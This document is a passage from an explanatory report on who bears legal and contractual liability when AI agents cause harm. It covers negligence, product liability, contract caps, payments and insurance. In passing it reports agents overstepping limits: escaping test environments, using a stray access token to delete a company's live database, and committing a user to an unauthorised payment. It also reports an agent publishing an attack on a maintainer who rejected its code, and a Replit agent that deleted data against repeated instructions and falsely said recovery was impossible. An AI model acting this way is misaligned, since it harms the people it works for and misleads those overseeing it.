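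The ruling is better for companies that supply agents than for users, since it treats what the agent did on the site as the user's own act. It is also narrow, because the court only estimated who is likely to win, considered only the two anti-hacking laws, and left open claims in contract and tort (wrongs such as carelessness that don't depend on a contract). The result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or that contacts websites directly from its provider's servers. EFF, a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, quotes the court as finding "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for AI agents.

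### Negligence and foreseeability

If the person harmed has no contract with anyone involved, their main legal claim is usually negligence. They must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused foreseeable harm.

The fullest official account of how this applies to AI comes from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. On 7 July 2026 it published its final legal statement on harm that nobody set out to cause, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The statement doesn't bind the courts. Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters, explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that it describes existing law and proposes no reforms. The statement also leaves out how AI systems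 form contracts, so it would not settle the organisers' claim against Heyneman.

The statement concludes that careless users of AI and providers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, but that providers of general-purpose models usually aren't liable for uses they could not foresee. Under this approach, a company that sells a refund agent to shops is more likely to be liable for a wrong payment than the company whose model the agent runs on.

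Autonomy makes a provider's liability more likely. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's view that it is "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on the system's capabilities, its level of autonomy, and how much supervision it had or should have had. Pinsent Masons summarises this as a sliding scale, on which a developer's risk of liability rises as the system needs less human input. The taskforce's view is more qualified, because it also covers deployers and makes the result depend on the facts.

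An agent's autonomy doesn't separate a company from the harm the agent causes in the way that another person's decision can. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's comparison with a knife manufacturer, who isn't generally liable for a stabbing because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. A clerk who reads a model's draft and sends it also makes a decision, although a less dramatic one. When an agent pays a refund by itself, no other person's decision comes between the company and the loss.

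Foreseeability is harder to apply because it depends on how a court describes the act. Hardly anyone could have predicted that an agent would buy a sponsorship from a Swiss businessman overnight, but many people could have predicted that an agent with access to messages might agree to something its user didn't want. Yao accepts that courts can treat failures of this general kind as foreseeable, but points out that foreseeability doesn't settle how to divide the blame between a user and a provider.

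The standard of care is also uncertain. An essay in the magazine *Noema* argues that under current US law, AI developers are liable only if they omit well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury. If a developer does all the usual testing and somebody still uses its model for a massive scam, the developer probably isn't liable, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents pose to third parties.

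Some recent incidents could test these rules. Stan (2026) reports in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and breached other organisations. Whoever ran those tests could not blame a customer, but a victim would still have to prove that the tester had been careless.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a case in which responsibility is more widely spread. In April, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran into a credential problem at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent found a cloud access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. PocketOS might blame Cursor, Anthropic or the cloud provider that allowed the deletion, and each company might reply that PocketOS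 should not have left the token where an agent could find it. PocketOS would have to prove separately that each company was careless, and its contracts with them may limit what it can recover.

### When there is no human wrongdoer

An employer is often liable for an employee's wrongs even if the employer did nothing wrong. Under this rule, called vicarious liability, the victim usually does not have to examine how the employer trained or supervised its staff.

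Suppose a shop clerk carelessly tells a customer that a cracked coffee machine is safe to use, and it scalds the customer. The shop will normally be liable for the clerk's carelessness, however well it trained them. If an AI agent sends the same message, the shop has no vicarious liability under the UKJT's analysis, because an AI agent isn't a legal person and cannot commit a wrong. The customer has to show that a person or company was careless, perhaps the shop in how it tested the agent. However, *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) considers it plausible that US courts could extend employer liability to AI agents that act for their designers or users.

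The gap may be smaller in practice than in theory. Liability in *Moffatt* also required a lack of reasonable care, but the tribunal found this without hearing how Air Canada had tested its chatbot. The UKJT also lists duties that a company cannot pass to anyone else. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) gives as examples a hospital's duty to treat patients safely and an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. A hospital that replaces a nurse's checks with an agent is likely to be liable for a resulting injury even if it chose the agent carefully. A shop's customers usually have no equivalent protection.

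In *Tort Law and AI*, Lim and Morgan (2024) expect the gap to grow as AI systems replace employees. They propose a statutory form of vicarious liability for AI, arguing that victims should not lose rights because a business has changed its technology. Legislators would have to decide what counts as a wrong by an agent. They could ask whether a careful employee would have done the same, but that test gives little guidance when the agent does something no employee could, such as comparing thousands of suppliers in a minute.

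Professionals such as lawyers, doctors and architects already have a duty to show the skill and care of a competent member of their profession, and that duty covers their use of AI. In the 2023 US case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. As Yao recounts, the court found that the lawyers had abandoned their role as gatekeepers by submitting the fake opinions and by defending them after others questioned whether they existed.

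Those lawyers had a clear moment to check the brief, just before they filed it. An agent that researches, drafts and files a document may remove that moment, but the lawyer still has the same duty. The UKJT adds that a professional could be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have. A lawyer may therefore have to use an agent and decide how many of its 200 steps to check before the profession has agreed on how many are enough.

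### What California's AB 316 does

In California, any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff can no longer argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". AB 316, now California *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars this defense.

The section removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. A defendant may still present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that another person or entity was partly at fault.

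If Heyneman sued Shortwave in California, Shortwave couldn't avoid liability just by arguing that the agent chose the sponsorship on its own. It could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the purchase or that Heyneman gave the agent too much freedom. AB 316 defines AI to include systems with varying levels of autonomy, so the law also applies to chatbots. A company in California therefore could not use an argument like Air Canada's.

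### The EU's new rules on defective products

Under product liability law, a victim can often recover damages without proving that anyone was careless. English product liability law is currently little help to people harmed by agents, because its strict liability for defective products probably doesn't cover pure software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the rules. The EU has already extended its rules to software in its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853).

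The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to cover earlier products. It expressly treats software as a product, whether the software runs on the user's computer or on a remote server, so the directive covers both chatbots and agents. It does not cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity.

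A claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered a kind of damage the directive covers, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning or gain new features after release.

Providers often change agents after release, so liability for defects that appear later is important. Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. Under the new directive, it can't use this defence if the defect comes from software or updates within its control, or from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates. If a provider updates an agent in March and the agent begins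 deleting files that it previously left alone, the provider can't defend itself by showing that the agent worked well when the customer bought it in January. English negligence law may develop in a similar direction. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* notes the UKJT's view that software updates could support a finding that an application's developer owes a duty of care.

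A manufacturer may still have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the manufacturer controlled the product. Providers will probably rely on this defence when an agent does something that no test revealed. Claimants can reply that agents are already known to exceed their instructions sometimes.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a claim. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it holds. If the defendant does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The defendant can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

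However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for certain kinds of damage. It would not cover most of the losses agents caused in the cases described so far, even if they had occurred in Europe after it took effect.

| Loss | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A heating agent overheats a boiler and burns a tenant | Yes, as personal injury |
| A companion chatbot contributes to a medically recognised psychological illness | Yes, if the claimant can prove a defect and a causal link |
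| An agent deletes a family's photos | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost |
| An agent deletes a mailbox that its owner uses partly for work | No, because the data serve a professional purpose |
| A coding agent deletes PocketOS's database | No, because a company cannot claim |
| An agent commits its user to a sponsorship | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A chatbot misstates a refund policy | No, for the same reason |

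The victims in the last four rows can still sue under national law, but they usually have to prove carelessness or a breach of contract. The EU proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but later dropped it.

### Yao's three types of interaction

None of these routes fully settles who should pay when a user sets a goal and an agent chooses a harmful way to pursue it. Yao tries to fill this gap by looking at how the person and the AI system shared the planning, and comparing each arrangement with one that courts already know. Yao identifies three main types of arrangement, one of which has two forms.

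| Type of interaction | Familiar comparison | Who should generally be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: a person controls each step | A person using an ordinary product | The provider, if the tool was defective or lacked warnings |
| Collaborative planning, with the agent following a person's goal | A client who hires an independent contractor | The provider or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the harmful step |
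| Collaborative planning, with a person following the system's advice | A professional who relies on a consultant | The professional, or the provider if the system hid its uncertainty |
| Autonomous drift: the system pursues a goal that nobody set | An employee who abandons the job for a private errand | The provider, under strict product liability |

Yao would have courts classify a harmful step by checking the agent's log for a goal that a person had set and a chain of sub-goals or tool calls linking that goal to the step. Courts would also check whether the step fell within the agent's permissions, and whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without asking for confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or legally significant.

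In the Davos case, Heyneman had set a goal, and buying a sponsorship was one way to achieve it. Yao therefore classifies the case as collaborative planning, even though the payment was unauthorised. Shortwave or another supplier may be liable if the agent could agree to payments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts, he would bear part of the loss.

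This seems fair, but the comparison with a contractor has two weaknesses. First, a client usually isn't liable for a contractor's wrongs, but the victim can sue the contractor. An AI agent can't be sued, so Yao makes the company that equipped it liable, which goes further than the comparison alone supports. Second, the contractor rule concerns injuries to others, while the organisers' claim against Heyneman would be for payment under a contract. That claim depends on whether the agent had actual or apparent authority, so Heyneman might owe the fee even if Yao's approach would let him recover it from Shortwave.

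The attack on a software maintainer is harder to classify. In February 2026, the maintainer, Shambaugh, reported that a coding agent had published a "hit piece" about him after its proposed code was rejected. According to Yao, the agent's operator had reportedly given it minimal instructions and broad freedom to find bugs, submit fixes, respond to comments and blog. The operator did not review the post before the agent published it.

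Yao divides the incident into stages. It began as collaborative planning, because the operator had set a lawful goal. It moved towards autonomous drift when the agent responded to criticism of its code by attacking a person. Publication then raised the question, as the Davos payment had, of why the system allowed such a step without confirmation. The operator's share of the blame would depend on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. A company that supplied the system could still bear the main liability if the system had no permission limits or review step for publishing.

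The boundary between these stages depends on the agent's purpose. The attack was an unauthorised means to the operator's goal if it was meant to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code, but if it was retaliation, the agent had adopted a new goal. The log may not show which it was, because an agent's account of its reasons is unreliable. There may also be no company worth suing, since OpenClaw-style software is open source and anyone can run it on their own computer.

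Defamation law might provide a more direct route to liability. In the UKJT's view, a person publishes a statement if they participated in or authorised its publication. A person is more likely to have done so if they review the AI's output first, or deliberately use AI to publish statements to the public as part of a business. Neither applies to an operator who runs an agent as a hobby and never reads its posts. This could reward operators for not checking what their agents publish, unless a court decides that allowing an agent to blog amounts to authorising its posts.

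Yao uses these cases to develop a "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers. An agent should ask for confirmation before high-risk actions, disclose uncertainty, check regularly that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep tamper-evident logs. Courts can verify these features more easily than they can judge whether a model's output was reasonable. But courts have not tested the framework, and Yao accepts that users may approve confirmation requests by habit. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command. Confirmation requests might therefore shift blame to the user more reliably than they prevent harm.

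### Should liability be strict, or is existing law enough?

Some authors favor strict liability, which would avoid these questions about planning and fault. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Position Paper* (2022) proposed it for high-risk and general-purpose AI systems. The paper argued that courts know less about the technology than its developers and would struggle to determine how much care was enough. US law already imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, which *Insuring emerging risks* defines as unusual activities that remain highly risky even with reasonable care.

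Strict liability can also give companies a reason to do more than the industry norm. Suppose a confirmation step for every financial commitment would cost a provider $2 million a year and prevent $5 million in losses to its users. If no competitor offers one, users may struggle to prove that omitting it is negligent, so the provider saves $2 million by leaving it out. If the provider has to pay for the losses whether or not it was careless, it saves $3 million by adding the step.

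The best objection to strict liability is that it could discourage companies from using agents that are safer than people. Suppose a shop's clerks make five harmful errors per 10,000 refunds and its agent makes one. If customers can prove carelessness in only a tenth of the clerks' errors, but the shop is strictly liable for all of the agent's, it pays twice as often with the agent, even though the agent makes a fifth as many errors. Lim and Morgan's principle that the law should neither favour nor penalise a new technology with the same level of risk would count against strict liability. Their statutory vicarious liability would be closer to neutral, because the shop would pay for an agent's wrongs as it does for an employee's.

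Strict liability also doesn't determine which of several companies should pay, and claimants must still prove causation. It may suit cases where there is an obvious person to hold liable. The policy group interface suggests the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a possible model. While a car is driving itself, the manufacturer or software developer is responsible for offences that result from how it drives, rather than the person in the driver's seat. Coding agents also have settings that switch off approval, so the law could shift liability in a similar way when a user switches off approval. But a general-purpose agent's behaviour is harder for a court to separate from the user's instructions than a car's driving is.

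The UKJT takes the opposite position, that English law needs no special liability regime for AI. Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) reports the taskforce's conclusion that contract, negligence and product liability already provide the necessary tools. This view has considerable merit, because courts have adapted the same principles to many earlier technologies, and Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot failed under ordinary law. However, the taskforce exists partly to promote the use of English law, and it had few AI cases to test its conclusions against.

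Existing law can give a clear answer that leaves the victim with nothing. Freshfields quotes the taskforce as accepting that, outside the narrow scope of product liability, "the risk of harm lies where it falls" if nobody was at fault. Defenders of existing law can reply that this is also true of many accidents that don't involve AI. But if businesses replace employees with agents, victims who could once rely on vicarious liability will have to prove that a company was careless. The case for reform is therefore stronger for strangers harmed by a business's agent than for companies such as PocketOS, which can choose their suppliers and sometimes negotiate terms.

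### How logs decide causation

Under any of these rules, a claimant has to connect the loss to something the defendant did or supplied. The usual test is whether the loss would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. A claimant harmed by a chatbot's answer may need only the answer and proof that they relied on it, but an agent's harmful step may follow hundreds of others.

Suppose the shop's agent refunds $1,800 for the $180 coffee machine. The customer may have hidden an instruction in the message, which would suggest fraud. Alternatively, the shop's policy file may have contained an extra zero, the payment tool may have misread a decimal point, or the model may have written the wrong amount. The likely defendant is different in each case. The bank statement would look the same in all four, but the log may show which one happened.

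Even with a complete log, the "but for" test can be difficult to meet. If Heyneman argued that Shortwave should have required confirmation, he would have to show that he would probably have refused the payment. A provider could cite evidence that most people approve whatever appears on the screen. Heyneman could reply convincingly that few people would knowingly approve a $31,000 payment they couldn't afford, but a developer who had already approved 50 routine commands that day might not have a good reply.

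When several parties were careless, English courts sometimes relax the test for causation. Mishcon de Reya explains that if each party contributed to a single harm, but no contribution was necessary or sufficient by itself, it may be enough to show that the defendant "materially contributed to the damage". The UKJT sees no reason in principle why this could not apply to AI. It could help claimants when an agent fails because of a combination of a weak model, a badly designed harness and careless permissions. However, the Law Gazette reports the drafters' warning that "liability gaps" may emerge when claimants cannot prove what caused an autonomous system's decision.

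The company with the best log is often the one the claimant wants to sue, so it has a reason to record little or delete records early. Courts have long dealt with this by drawing an adverse inference, which means they assume that missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. The tribunal did this to Air Canada, although the missing evidence concerned a price rather than a log. The airline gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so the tribunal accepted Moffatt's figure of about $380 for each flight.

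Yao would apply the same idea to agents. If a provider or deployer controlled the logging and the records are missing, incomplete or easy to alter, a court could treat this as evidence of a defective design or require the company to prove that it wasn't responsible. The EU directive partly does this by presuming that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. A court could find it harder to penalise a deployer that deleted its logs on a fixed schedule to protect customers' privacy, before anyone had complained.

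These rules help only claimants who know whom to sue. According to the title of Shambaugh's last report on the attack, the operator "came forward". If the operator had stayed silent, Shambaugh would have had the agent's post and public comments, but the log would have been on the computer of someone he could not identify.

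## How do contracts divide the loss?

A business that deploys an agent usually knows which company supplied it, because they have a contract. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin expect contracts to be the most important legal framework for AI harm in most commercial settings (*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, 2026). A contract can settle who pays even if a court would otherwise have held the supplier liable.

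### From the model provider to the customer

Suppose a software company builds the online shop's refund agent on another company's model. The model provider has a contract with the builder, the builder has one with the shop, and the shop has one with each customer. Each party can normally make a contract claim only against a party it has a contract with. If the agent refunds $1,800 for a $180 coffee machine, the shop loses $1,620. To recover that from the builder, the shop has to show that the builder broke a promise or was careless. The builder then has to show the same about the model provider to pass the loss on again. Either claim can fail, and by default the loss stays with the shop.

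A supplier's protection can also fail to reach the business that uses the agent. Anthropic promises to defend its direct customers against certain copyright claims, but not its customers' customers. IPsoft, which sells AI software to businesses, does not cover claims that AI output infringes copyright. If a shop buys its agent from a builder that is Anthropic's customer and has terms like IPsoft's, the shop could have no copyright protection from either company.

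Bishop and Richards-Gaskin explain that a hospital that has to compensate a patient for harm from a defective AI diagnostic tool could ask the tool's developer to contribute, unless the hospital's contract with the developer limits or rules out such a claim.

### Four terms that decide what a provider pays

A disclaimer of warranties withdraws promises about quality that the law might otherwise read into a contract. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers receive the services and their outputs "as is", with no promise that they are accurate or free of errors. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates this version to 17 June 2025. OpenAI offers slightly more in its business agreement of May 2025, which guarantees that its services will match their documentation "in all material respects". If the documentation states that an agent asks before leaving its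 sandbox, and the agent leaves without asking, the deployer may have a claim. A March 2025 study by TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre, cited by State of AI, found such guarantees in only 17% of AI contracts.

An exclusion of consequential loss removes liability for knock-on losses, such as the sales a shop misses while its database is down. Liability for direct losses, such as the cost of restoring the database, normally remains. The line between them is often unclear, so many contracts list examples. Anthropic's list includes lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data.

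A cap limits what a company will pay for any remaining loss. Anthropic and OpenAI both set it at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months, and the TermScout study found that 88% of AI vendors had some cap. OpenAI lifts both the cap and the exclusion in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct, while Anthropic's published terms make an exception only for indemnities. For beta products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and OpenAI accepts no liability. Deployers should check whether a new agent feature is in beta before they try it.

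An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss, usually the cost of a claim by an outsider. Neither company caps its indemnities, so they can be worth far more than the customer's fees. Customers give indemnities too. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer that builds an application on OpenAI's models must indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims related to that application. If the shop built its own agent this way and an outsider won $1 million from OpenAI for harm the agent caused, the shop might have to pay all of it. If the same fault cost the shop $1 million, the shop could recover at most a year's fees from OpenAI, unless it could prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

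### Copyright is covered, but purchases and deletions are not

Providers make their most generous promises about generated content. JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers* lists Microsoft, Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI, IBM and Google as already offering copyright protection when Anthropic joined them in late 2023. The table compares three providers' published terms, including OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026).

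| Provider and version | What the indemnity covers | Main conditions | Responsibility for an agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2025 | Claims that paid use of the service, its training data or its outputs violate intellectual property rights | No cover where the claim arises from the customer's inputs or changes, or from combination with other technology | Customer is responsible for "all activity under its account" |
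| Google Cloud, mid-2026 | Claims that unmodified output, or Google's use of training data, infringes such rights | For output, only listed, paid services; no cover if the customer disables or disregards filters or source citations | Customer is "solely responsible" |
| OpenAI, 13 November 2026 | Claims that a business customer's use or distribution of output infringes such rights | No cover if the customer ignored safety features, changed the output or combined it with others' products | User is "responsible for actions they take" |

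None of the three promises to cover a mistaken purchase or deletion. Google is the most explicit about this. Its list of indemnified services includes Gemini Enterprise, which businesses use to run agents, but its terms state that an agent's actions "are not Generated Output". Google may therefore have to defend the shop if its agent writes a product description that copies a competitor's, but owes nothing under the indemnity if the agent deletes the shop's catalogue.

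The text of an agent's email is probably an output, so a copyright indemnity might apply if the email reproduces somebody's article. It would not apply if the email defamed somebody, as the coding agent's "hit piece" may have done, because these indemnities cover only intellectual property claims.

Even the copyright protection may be worth less for agents. A coding agent's work is nearly always combined with software from other companies. Anthropic excludes a claim only to the extent that it arises from such a combination. OpenAI excludes claims wherever the output was "used in combination with" other companies' products. If a court read that wording literally, it would exclude much of what a coding agent produces.

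Recent contract changes have mostly added to customers' responsibilities. Google Cloud first added terms for agents in April 2025, according to its change log. In October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, Google expanded the indemnity it receives from customers to cover breaches involving their AI agents. OpenAI now expects users to set limits, review what their agents do and provide oversight that suits the task, so a deployer that leaves an agent unattended overnight will find it harder to blame OpenAI for the result.

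A reasonable explanation for the difference between content and actions is that many copyright claims concern how a provider trained its model, so the provider would have to fight them anyway and can do so once for all its customers. When an agent deletes something, the cost depends much more on what each customer connected to the agent. But providers adopted copyright indemnities partly to reassure business customers, and similar pressure could lead them to cover some actions. Large customers may already be able to negotiate better terms than the published ones.

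### An agent deletes $400,000 of data

Suppose a company has paid its provider $30,000 over the past 12 months, and its AI agent deletes a database that has no backup. The company spends $250,000 rebuilding the data and loses $150,000 in profit in the meantime. The contract with the provider excludes consequential loss and caps liability at 12 months' fees.

If the provider neither broke the contract nor acted carelessly, the company bears the whole $400,000. If the provider was at fault, the exclusion prevents the company from recovering the $150,000 of lost profit, and the cap limits its recovery on the other $250,000 to $30,000. The company still bears $370,000, or 92.5% of the loss. Small changes to the contract or the facts can alter this split.

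| Situation, assuming the provider was at fault | Provider pays at most | Deployer bears at least |
|---|---|---|
| The contract excludes lost profits and caps liability at $30,000 | $30,000 | $370,000 |
| The contract also excludes lost data | $0 | $400,000 |
| The agent was a beta product with a $1,000 cap | $1,000 | $399,000 |
| Gross negligence lifts both the exclusion and the cap | $400,000 | $0 |

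Anthropic's terms could produce the result in the second row, because they list lost data among the excluded damages. A customer might argue that the exclusion covers only knock-on losses of data, and that the cost of rebuilding a deleted database is a direct loss.

The cap is so low that the exclusion of lost profits doesn't change the first result. The exclusion matters when the direct loss is below the cap. If the company had a backup and could restore the data for $10,000, the provider would owe $10,000, but the exclusion would prevent the company from recovering any profit it lost during the repair.

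The model provider may pay even less if a separate company built the agent. Suppose the deployer paid the builder $30,000 a year, the builder paid the model provider $8,000 a year for the same work, and both contracts cap liability at a year's fees. The deployer can recover up to $30,000 from the builder, which can recover up to $8,000 from the model provider. Even if the model caused the whole loss, its provider pays no more than 2% of it.

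### Who pays for an unwanted purchase?

Rules about who is responsible for an agent's actions are developing fastest in payments, where banks and shops already have procedures for disputes. When a thief uses a stolen card number online, the bank normally reverses the payment and the shop often bears the loss. Cardholders have to pay for purchases they make themselves. An agent's mistaken purchase fits neither case well, because the cardholder gave the agent access but did not choose the item.

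One response is to record what the user authorised. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes protocols that let a shop see the limits of an agent's authority. In the Agent Payments Protocol, as Google announced it in September 2025, the user digitally signs a "mandate". A user who is present for the purchase signs the exact basket and price, while a user who will be absent signs instructions in advance, such as a spending limit. Visa and Mastercard have developed tokens that replace the card number and can identify the agent using them.

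Suppose a user asks for a coffee machine under $200 and the agent buys one for $1,800. The purchase will be hard to dispute if the user signed the $1,800 basket. If they signed only a $200 limit, that record supports their complaint but doesn't settle whether the shop, the bank or the agent's provider should pay. ConductAtlas finds no clear division of liability for unwanted purchases among the AI provider, the payment network and the card issuer.

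Companies have written terms that favour themselves. OpenAI makes users responsible for their agents' transactions and tells them to raise errors with the bank or payment provider. Stripe's *Consumer Terms of Service* make the buyer responsible for the purchase and the seller responsible for the goods. Machine Herald (2026), a machine-written news site, reports that the retailer Target treats an agent's purchases as "authorized by you", and that courts have not yet tested how the rules on unauthorised payments apply to such purchases.

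In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits what consumers lose through unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers. CBA, the trade association for American consumer banks, considers the Act's application to agents "uncertain". The Act generally doesn't count a payment as unauthorised if the consumer gave the card or login to the person who made it. Under official guidance, this holds even if that person spends more than the consumer allowed, unless the consumer has told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. By analogy, a purchase by an agent that the user connected to an account is probably authorised, even if the user never wanted the item. The analogy is imperfect because an agent isn't a person. A user would also have a better argument that a payment was unauthorised if a fraudster had hijacked the agent than if the agent had chosen badly.

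A separate law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but that limit also depends on whether whoever used the card had authority, including authority the cardholder only appeared to give.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act may give buyers another way to avoid a loss. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, individuals can cancel an automated transaction if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, and a company cannot remove this right by contract. This gives companies a good reason to add confirmation prompts and purchase limits. However, the Act refers to errors an individual makes when dealing with someone else's software, so it may not cover a mistake by the buyer's own agent.

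### Should the deployer bear the loss?

The deployer decides what the agent can reach, and often only the deployer knows how much is at stake. A provider usually charges the same for a model call whether the agent is editing a test file or the only copy of a $400,000 database. If a backup would cost $2,000 a year, the deployer is the obvious party to buy it, and is more likely to if it bears the loss. A provider that covered every deletion would have to raise its prices for everyone, so careful customers would help pay for the losses of careless ones.

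The best argument for shifting losses to the provider is that only the provider can correct a fault in the model, and one correction helps every customer. If a $1 million improvement prevented ten deletions like the one above, it would save customers $4 million. With a $30,000 cap for each deletion, it would save the provider at most $300,000 in compensation. The provider might still make the improvement to avoid losing customers, but the contract gives it little reason to.

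Leaving losses with deployers can also reduce what they save by using agents. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* that organisations keep human approval so that somebody remains accountable for a costly mistake.

A fairer contract would divide losses according to which company's controls failed. If the deployer gave the agent permission to delete the live database, the deployer would pay. If the deployer had required approval for deletions and the provider's software skipped it, the provider would pay, up to a cap well above a year's fees. OpenAI's guarantee that its services match their documentation partly does this, but the ordinary cap still applies. Such a contract would also need a reliable log. It would not settle every case, since a model can misuse a permission that was sensible to grant.

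### When the law overrides the contract

Courts are more willing to strike down one-sided terms when the customer is a consumer. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that American courts might find a term unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce, if it makes users responsible for everything their agents buy. ConductAtlas notes that the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive prohibits terms that create a significant imbalance against the consumer, while American courts generally enforce broad indemnities between businesses.

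Some rules also protect businesses. Google Cloud revised its terms in November 2023 to comply with Australia's law on unfair contract terms, which covers small businesses. Under English law, a company cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and limits on its liability for other negligent harm generally must be reasonable.

Caps also cannot reduce individuals' valid claims under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. That would include a cap like OpenAI's, which ConductAtlas' *Limitation of Liability* reports is $100 or 12 months' payments, whichever is more, for ChatGPT users. The directive does not protect businesses, so the cap in their contract would usually stand.

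## Do existing insurance policies cover what an agent does?

When a contract caps what the provider owes, the deployer may try to recover the rest of its loss from its own insurer. Insurers designed the policies in the table before anyone used AI agents, and most businesses already hold some of them. Policy wording varies, so the descriptions are only a general guide.

| Policy | What it normally pays for | Example involving a query-answering model |
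|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The policyholder's own costs after a security incident, such as recovery work and lost income, and claims over leaked data | A chatbot reveals one customer's details to another |
| Professional liability, also called errors and omissions | Clients' claims that negligent advice or services cost them money | An accountant passes on a model's wrong tax advice |
| General liability | Outsiders' claims for injury, property damage and some other wrongs, including defamation | A shop's AI-written advertisement defames a rival |
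| Product liability | Claims that goods the policyholder sold injured someone or damaged property | A model writes wrong safety instructions for a heater |
| Directors' and officers' liability | Claims against a company's leaders over how they ran it | Investors sue over exaggerated claims about a chatbot's accuracy |

These policies cover the usual losses from a query-answering model fairly well, because people have long caused the same losses. Trout and colleagues observe that a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted material creates much the same legal risk as an employee who does so. But general liability usually covers copyright infringement only in the policyholder's own advertising, so publishers and software companies tend to buy separate media or technology cover.

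The sums involved vary widely. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the solar installer Wolf River Electric is suing Google for at least $110 million over allegedly false statements in its AI search summaries. Air Canada's C$812, by contrast, would be below the deductible (the part of a loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything) on almost any business policy.

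The losses an agent causes are harder to insure because many of them fall on the business that runs it, while liability policies pay only for claims by other people. If the shop's agent refunds $1,800 for a $180 coffee machine, nobody sues the shop, so its liability policies don't help. Cyber policies cover some of a business's own losses, but according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, most require a specific security event, such as an attack on a server. Zhu stresses that an agent can cause a large loss without a network breach.

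If a fraudster talked the agent into the refund, the shop might claim on a crime policy, which covers theft and some kinds of fraud, but the insurer might object that the shop's own agent chose to pay. Rosanes expects a similar dispute over whether the transfer was voluntary or fraudulent in cases like that of the engineering firm Arup, where an employee sent criminals about $25 million in 2024 after they impersonated executives on video calls.

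### The Replit deletion, policy by policy

In July 2025, a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to SaaStr, a community for software businesses. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with the agent, which came from Replit, whose customers create software by describing what they want. According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had told the agent to stop changing the code, eleven times in capital letters. The agent had direct access to the live data because Replit used one database for both testing and real use.

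Fortune (2025) gives almost the same numbers, but it relied on Lemkin's posts. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, provides better confirmation. In a reply that appears in LatestLY, he accepted that the agent had deleted data from the production database and called this "unacceptable". NDTV describes the loss of a code base, but Lemkin and Masad both wrote about a database.

According to the first-hand accounts, SaaStr also got its data back. The agent had told Lemkin that this was impossible, but he later posted that "the rollback did work". The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The lasting harm was therefore mostly lost time and worry, and Masad promised a refund. According to Replit's *Production databases*, its agent can no longer modify the live database.

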